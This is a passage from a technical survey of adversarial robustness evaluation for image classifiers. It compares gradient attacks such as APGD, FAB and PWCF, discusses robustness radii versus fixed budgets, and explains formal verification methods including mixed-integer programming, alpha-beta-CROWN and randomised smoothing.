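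| Network | APGD, ℓ1 | FAB, ℓ1 | APGD, ℓ2 | FAB, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96% | 83% | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| Training for provable robustness | 83% | 71% | 81.1% | 84.1% |
| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 89% | 89% | 96.6% | 96.8% |
| Irregular activation function | 91% | 10% | 92.8% | 1.4% |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 97% | 85% | 96.0% | 93.6% |

FAB is competitive in ℓ2 except on the network with an irregular activation function, where it fails almost completely. In ℓ1 it is clearly behind APGD on four of the five networks, so PWCF's ℓ1 lead may come partly from being compared with a weak attack. A stronger comparison would use APGD with the budget search, or PDPGD, which has the highest average ℓ1 score of the attacks on CIFAR-10 (93.2%).

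In ℓ∞, the targeted and untargeted versions of APGD had the two highest average scores on CIFAR-10, 97.6% and 97.5%. No attack reached 100% under any distance, which Cinà and colleagues take as support for combining attacks.

The same attack can give very different results in different software. For CIFAR-10 in ℓ1, APGD scored 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in the ART library. ART used five random starts per budget instead of one, so it ran out of passes before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet in ℓ∞, the original code scored 39.1% with cross-entropy, and another library scored 97% with the DLR loss. The differences between APGD and PWCF with the margin loss are small compared with these gaps.

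PWCF could be added to the benchmark without rerunning the old attacks. The limit of 2,000 passes would be a severe test, because it allows at most 1,000 iterations with one forward and one backward pass each. PWCF's ten short starts for the min-radius problem use 500 iterations, and its second stage alone normally has a limit of 4,000.

### Running times

Liang and colleagues timed the methods on the same small sets of images, using an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor. They ran APGD and FAB from five random starts, with 100 iterations each, and PWCF with its usual tolerances.

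On the max-loss problem, PWCF took roughly ten times as long as APGD. PWCF ran at most 800 iterations and APGD ran 500, so each PWCF iteration must have taken at least about six times as long. This is consistent with PWCF having to solve quadratic problems and run the network extra times in its line search.

On the min-radius problem, PWCF was faster than FAB on average, despite its large iteration limit, except in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10. PWCF's smaller ℓ1 radii therefore did not require more time.

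Running PWCF only on the images that survive APGD can reduce the extra time spent on the max-loss problem. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, this would take 6,733 runs to find 7 more adversarial examples, or about one per 960 runs. On ImageNet-100 in ℓ2, it would take 2,043 runs to find 20 more, or about one per 100.

### Radius or robust accuracy at one budget

Liang and colleagues argue that evaluations should report the robustness radius instead of robust accuracy at a preset budget. A further reason they give is that radii identify the images on which a network is least robust. They also suggest that the supposed trade-off between clean and robust accuracy only means that ordinary and adversarially trained networks are most robust at different budgets.

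AttackBench supports part of this argument. Cinà and colleagues criticise tests at a single budget because such tests don't show how an attack performs at other budgets. The area in their score is closely related to the radius, because robust accuracy at ε is the share of images with a radius above ε. The area under the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε therefore equals the mean radius.

A fixed budget, however, makes networks comparable because everyone tests them against the same set of changes. It also limits the effect of errors in the search. If an attack overestimates every radius by 10%, the mean radius is 10% too large, but the error affects robust accuracy only through images whose true radius is just below the budget.

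Robustness that hardly matters can also increase the mean radius. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ1, PWCF's estimates had a mean of 12.02 but a median of 7.29, so a minority of very robust images raised the mean considerably. Doubling those images' radii would raise it further, even if people could already see changes of that size. A budget based on human judgements would avoid this, but the conventional budgets are not based on them.

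The two kinds of method also differ in practical sample size. With 88 images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, compared with 0.5 points for 10,000 images. The top two networks on RobustBench differ by 0.61 points, so radii for a few dozen images could not rank them.

The best report would give the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget and mark the conventional budget. An evaluator who has not computed the radii can estimate the curve by running a fast attack at several budgets.

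### Which method to use

AutoAttack is the sensible choice for a standard test of robust accuracy in ℓ2 or ℓ∞, because it is fast enough to run on the full test set and its results can be compared with those for other networks. If time remains, the first step is to adapt the attack to any unusual component of the network. PWCF with the margin loss is a reasonable further check on the images that remain unbroken, especially in ℓ2, where it broke the most additional images. RobustBench accepts better attacks and adaptive evaluations, so a lower robust accuracy can also correct the published figure.

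The case for using PWCF is stronger for ℓ1 radii, where it clearly beat FAB and took no longer. APGD with a budget search is a good second method for ℓ1 radii and the better first choice for ℓ∞ radii. For ℓ2 radii, FAB and PWCF are about equally good on ordinary networks, but FAB is a poor choice when the network may have misleading gradients.

The standard versions of APGD and FAB do not apply to distances without a simple projection, so PWCF is the natural starting point for those. PWCF should not be run with cross-entropy as its only loss, whatever the distance. A quick comparison with APGD on a hundred images in ℓ∞ would have revealed the failure described above.

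## Checking attack results against proven bounds

The CIFAR-10 network still classified 67.26% of the images correctly after ℓ∞ attacks by both APGD and PWCF. Further attacks can only lower this figure, and they cannot prove that an image is robust. A verifier can, because it checks all permitted perturbations at once. It returns a counterexample, a proof that no permitted perturbation causes a mistake, or no decision. A complete verifier always finds a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time, while an incomplete one may never find either.

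Take a network with a single pixel, whose change $t$ can range from −0.1 to 0.1, and let its margin loss be

$$\ell(t) = \max(t, 0) - 2\max(t - 0.05, 0) - 0.06.$$

The loss is −0.06 for every negative $t$, rises to −0.01 at $t = 0.05$ and falls back to −0.06 at $t = 0.1$. It is never positive, so the image is robust. But the gradient is zero at every negative $t$, so a gradient attack that starts there does not move. If the constant were −0.04 instead of −0.06, the attack would fail in the same way, although $t = 0.05$ would then be an adversarial example. A complete verifier would prove the image robust in the first case and find an adversarial example in the second.

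### Exact verification by mixed-integer programming

Tjeng and colleagues rewrite the network as a mixed-integer linear program, in which the objective and constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU unit gets an extra variable $a$, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. If the unit's input $t$ always lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, its output $y = \max(t, 0)$ is equivalent to

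$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge t, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le t - l\,(1 - a), \qquad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The first unit in the example has $l = -0.1$ and $u = 0.1$. With $a = 0$, the third constraint gives $y \le 0$, so $y = 0$, and the second constraint then requires $t \le 0$. With $a = 1$, the second and fourth constraints give $y = t$, and the first requires $t \ge 0$. The two units together have three possible cases, since the second unit cannot be on while the first unit is off.

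| First unit | Second unit | Range of $t$ | Highest margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −0.1 to 0 | −0.06 |
| on | off | 0 to 0.05 | −0.01 |
| on | on | 0.05 to 0.1 | −0.01 |

The exact maximum is −0.01, which proves that the image is robust.

A real network has far too many cases to list, so the solver starts by letting every $a$ take fractional values. This makes the problem easy to solve but allows some outputs that the units cannot produce. At $t = 0$, for example, $a = 0.5$ allows the first unit an output of 0.05 instead of 0. The maximum of this looser problem is at least as high as the true maximum, so if it is negative, the proof is complete. Otherwise the solver splits the problem in two, with one $a$ fixed at 0 in the first half and at 1 in the second, and treats each half in the same way.

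Units that cannot switch within the budget need no $a$, so tight values of $l$ and $u$ make verification much faster. Tjeng and colleagues compute rough values first and refine them only where this could help. On their digit classifier with 4,804 units, verification took 3.5 seconds per image on average. It took 58 seconds when they calculated $l$ and $u$ for all valid images instead of only those within the budget, and more than an hour when they replaced each pair with a symmetric range. Verification time also depends on training. A network of the same design took 136 seconds per image when trained on PGD examples instead of against a provable worst-case loss, because about 546 units could switch instead of 121.

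### Branch and bound with linear bounds

Solving a linear program for every case is too slow for larger networks. α,β-CROWN mostly uses a faster kind of bound. It replaces each ReLU with straight lines above and below it and combines these lines through the layers on a graphics processor. It won the competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

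In the example, the line $0.5(t + 0.1)$ lies on or above the first unit's output throughout the range. The second unit has a negative weight, so it needs a line below its output, and any line $\alpha(t - 0.05)$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 will do. This gives

$$\ell(t) \le 0.5(t + 0.1) - 2\alpha(t - 0.05) - 0.06.$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the right-hand side can reach 0.04. The verifier improves $\alpha$ by gradient steps, and the best value, 0.25, lowers the bound to 0.015. This is still above zero, so there is no proof yet.

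The verifier now branches on the first unit. If the unit is off, its output is zero, and the loss is at most −0.06. If it is on, its output is exactly $t$, and $\alpha = 0.5$ gives a bound of $t - (t - 0.05) - 0.06 = -0.01$. Both bounds are negative, so one split completes the proof.

When the input has thousands of pixels and the verifier forces a hidden unit on, this condition cuts the permitted set along a slanted surface, which bounds on single pixels cannot describe. The verifier can still use the condition by adding $\beta z$ to an upper bound, where $z \ge 0$ is the unit's input. The bound stays valid for any $\beta \ge 0$, so the verifier adjusts $\beta$ to make the final bound as low as possible. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) introduced this technique and reports speeds up to a thousand times those of branch and bound with linear programs. If the verifier stops before it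 has settled every branch, its bounds are still valid but may be too loose for a proof.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing replaces the classifier with one that is easier to prove robust. The smoothed classifier $g$ adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image many times, runs the original network $f$ on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent class. Suppose that $f$ gives this class with a probability of at least $p > 1/2$. Then $g$ gives the same answer for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

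$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this in 2019.

The formula for $R$ comes from the worst case. When the image moves by $\delta$, its noisy copies move by $\delta$ too. Among all networks that give the class with probability $p$ before the move, the probability falls most for one with a flat decision boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. After the move, that network gives the class with probability $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$, which stays above 1/2 as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < R$.

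With σ = 0.25, a probability $p$ of 0.90 gives a radius of 0.32. Covering the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 requires $p$ to be at least 0.977. Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a deep network, so the evaluator estimates a lower limit from samples. If the network assigns the same class to all 100,000 noisy copies of an image, $p$ is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 0.95. The guarantee is therefore statistical, with a chance of up to 0.1% per image that the stated radius is too large.

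The guarantee also holds only for $g$. An adversarial example for $f$ does not contradict it, and a large radius for $g$ does not show that $f$ is robust when run without noise. The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works for networks of any size. However, the Gaussian version gives much weaker guarantees in ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ changes of up to $0.5/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.009$, or about 2 brightness steps instead of the usual 8.

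### Bracketing the true robust accuracy

Attacks err on the high side and proofs on the low side, so for the same network, test images, distance and budget,

$$\text{share proven robust} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy under attack}.$$

Tjeng and colleagues tested networks on the 10,000 MNIST test images, including one with a single hidden layer of 500 units. For perturbations of up to 0.1 in ℓ∞ norm, PGD gave an upper bound of 88.49% on this network's robust accuracy, and an earlier proof method gave a lower bound of 65.23%. The mixed-integer solver, limited to 20 minutes per image, lowered the upper bound and raised the lower bound.

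| Evidence | Proven robust | Undecided | Known mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD and the earlier proofs | 65.23% | 23.26% | 11.51% |
| Mixed-integer solver | 69.19% | 16.45% | 14.36% |

The solver found adversarial examples for 285 images that PGD had missed, so the true robust accuracy is between 69.19% and 85.64%. The earlier method had also proved 372 images robust on which the solver ran out of time. Adding them raises the lower limit to 72.91%, so it is useful to combine verifiers as well as attacks.

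This small network was harder to verify than a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units. At a budget of 8/255, the solver left only 0.31% of the images undecided for the larger network, so its robust accuracy is between 22.40% and 22.71%.

A bracket also shows when it is too early to compare networks. Ladner and colleagues report results for two CIFAR-10 networks trained to be easy to verify at a budget of 2/255. With up to 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN proved 66.04% of the images robust for the standard network and 60.28% for a wider version, but it ran out of time on 6.58% and 14.33%. Counting every undecided image as robust gives upper limits of 72.62% and 74.61%. The wider network may therefore be more robust, even though its proven accuracy is almost six points lower.

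In practice, the evaluator runs the attacks first and gives the verifier only the images on which every attack failed. If a later attack finds a feasible adversarial example for an image that the verifier has proven robust, one of the two programs has an error.

### How far attacks fall short of the exact answer

Three studies compared attacks with exact solutions. In the first, *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues used a digit classifier with three layers of 24 hidden units and a second copy with adversarial training. For each of ten images, they searched for the smallest changes that would make the network classify it as each of the nine other digits, giving 90 problems per network and distance metric. The Carlini–Wagner attack, a gradient method for the min-radius problem, gave a first answer. Reluplex, a complete verifier, then tested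 whether a closer adversarial example existed, and a binary search found the smallest distance to within 0.001.

| Network and distance | Problems solved | Attack, mean distance | Exact, mean distance | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

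The ordinary network in ℓ1 is missing because Reluplex solved only 6 of its 90 problems. In many cases the error was much larger than average, with the true distance 30% or 40% below the attack's, because gradient descent had ended in a local minimum. Random steps before the descent did not help much, but a small step towards the exact solution did. An attack that did badly on an image for one target class often did badly on that image for other classes.

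Tjeng and colleagues studied the max-loss problem on larger networks. They trained a separate network of the 4,804-unit design for each of four ℓ∞ budgets and found each network's exact robust accuracy.

| Budget | Robust accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.14 |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.09 |
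| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.76 |

PGD missed more adversarial examples at larger budgets. It was also far more likely to miss one when the image's true radius was close to the budget, which makes sense because few perturbations succeed in that case.

Marro and Lombardi ran the largest of the three comparisons. They trained three small architectures in three ways on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, for a total of 18 networks with roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and used more than 2,200 images from each dataset. For each image, they compared the smallest ℓ∞ distance found by seven attacks with the exact distance computed by Tjeng and colleagues' solver. On average, the attacks' distances were 4% to 5% too large for MNIST and about 2% for CIFAR-10. Faster attack settings did about as well as stronger ones, and the choice of attacks mattered more than their number.

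These averages are lower than those of Carlini and colleagues, probably in part because when one of the seven attacks does poorly on an image, another may do better. But Marro and Lombardi left out cases where the solver could not prove that it had found the minimum, on average 12% of the MNIST examples and 16% of the CIFAR-10 ones. Carlini and colleagues' figures likewise cover only the problems that Reluplex finished. If images that are hard for a verifier are also hard for attacks, both studies overstate how well attacks perform.

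None of the studies tested PWCF, but the local minima matter for it too, because a solution at a local minimum can pass both of its tests. PWCF also relies on random starts, so the unsuccessful random steps are another reason for caution, although they come from one very small network. The mean ℓ2 radii from PWCF and FAB differed by less than 2%, so given the errors, both could be further from the true value than from each other.

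Marro and Lombardi published their exact and approximate solutions as a dataset, UG100. Running PWCF on the same networks and images would show how often a solution that passes both tests is the closest adversarial example, and whether such solutions are better than those that fail either test.

### What verifiers could handle in 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP tests every verifier on the same problems, using cloud computers of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN came first in 2025. It came first again in 2026, against twelve other tools, and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Many of these problems concern small controllers and other networks that do not classify images, so its results on five sets of image classifiers give a better idea of the limits.

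| Problem set | Networks | Time per problem | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | residual networks, 2.5–3.8 million parameters | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | residual network, 3.6 million parameters | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10, transformers | 2 or 3 layers, about 70,000 parameters | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Certified training | 7-layer convolutional networks | 6 min on average | 27 | 11 | 22 |
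| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 138 million parameters | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters does not predict difficulty well. The largest network had no undecided problems, but some of its problems let only one pixel change, so the result does not show that solvers can verify such a network at a standard budget. The small transformers were much harder to verify, even at a budget of 1/255. The organisers of the first three sets had removed problems that a simple method could prove, so the undecided share would be lower on randomly chosen images. The certified-training set also contains a deliberately large share of hard cases.

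Verifiers are programs and can be wrong. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but Ladner and colleagues warn that this set may not expose false proofs, because its designers had removed nearly all images with known adversarial examples. A separate set, SoundnessBench, tests for false proofs by including counterexamples that PGD has difficulty finding. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of the 60 SoundnessBench problems, while a baseline tool that searches with PGD found none. α,β-CROWN also received one penalty on this set, and NeuralSAT, another leading tool, received eight. The penalties cover wrong answers and missing counterexamples, so a penalty does not necessarily mean a false proof.

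Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers when they run the network, and this can change the prediction very close to a decision boundary. Since 2026, the competition has required counterexamples to satisfy the input constraints exactly, so a PWCF solution slightly over the budget would have to be brought within it before it counted.

### Distances that proofs cover

In most of the competition's robustness problems, each input value has its own range, as with an ℓ∞ budget. Tjeng and colleagues' solver can also minimise ℓ1 and ℓ2 distances, and it accepts any set of perturbations that is a union of finitely many polyhedra. Carlini and colleagues added ℓ1 to Reluplex by writing $|t| = \max(2t, 0) - t$, which adds one ReLU unit for each of the 784 pixels.

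Neither these studies nor the competition's published problem descriptions give a proof for LPIPS. The distance is hard to encode because it divides activations by their length, which is not a piecewise linear operation. The budget also sets no direct limit on any single pixel, so a verifier would probably have to start from the full range of valid images. Most ReLU units could then be either active or inactive. Even on the small digit classifier, ignoring the budget at this stage made verification about 16 times slower.

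The competition's new problem format allows several networks and nonlinear operations, so it may at least be possible to state an LPIPS problem in it. A more readily available substitute is to describe realistic changes with a few numbers. In one competition problem set, a generative network turns such numbers into sheared versions of a digit, and the verifier checks a classifier on all of them. Six tools solved all 72 problems, but their proofs cover only the images the generator can produce.

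### Do only proofs measure robustness?

Carlini and colleagues argue for proofs because success against known attacks has been poor evidence of robustness. New attacks had already broken seven defences accepted at one machine-learning conference in 2018. A proof gives an absolute measurement because it also holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet. The researchers used proofs to confirm that adversarial training made their small network more robust. On the 35 problems that Reluplex solved for the network both without and with adversarial training, the mean distance to the closest adversarial example rose from 0.039 to 0.165, although the distance fell in 7 cases.

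The usual objection to relying on proofs is that they are too loose or unavailable for the networks people want to use. Tjeng and colleagues found that, on small networks, the best radius that incomplete methods could guarantee in ℓ∞ was less than half the true one. Training a network for verification can avoid this problem, but it lowers accuracy. The two CIFAR-10 networks trained for a budget of 8/255 in the 2026 competition had clean accuracies of 57.19% and 57.74%, and proven accuracies of 35.49% and 34.60%. The leading RobustBench model had a robust accuracy of 73.71% under attack at the same budget. Even if that figure were 20 points too high, the model's true robust accuracy would exceed the proven accuracy of either network.

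As a compromise, Carlini and colleagues propose applying a defence to a network small enough to verify and using the proofs as evidence about the defence in general. This can expose a defence that makes attacks fail without making the network more robust, but success on a network with 72 hidden units is weak evidence about one with millions. Marro and Lombardi suggest using attacks as approximate verifiers, because the distances their attacks found were almost exactly proportional to the true ones. To correct for the average error, an evaluator would first have to measure it on similar networks with exact solutions, and the corrected distance would still be an estimate without a guarantee.
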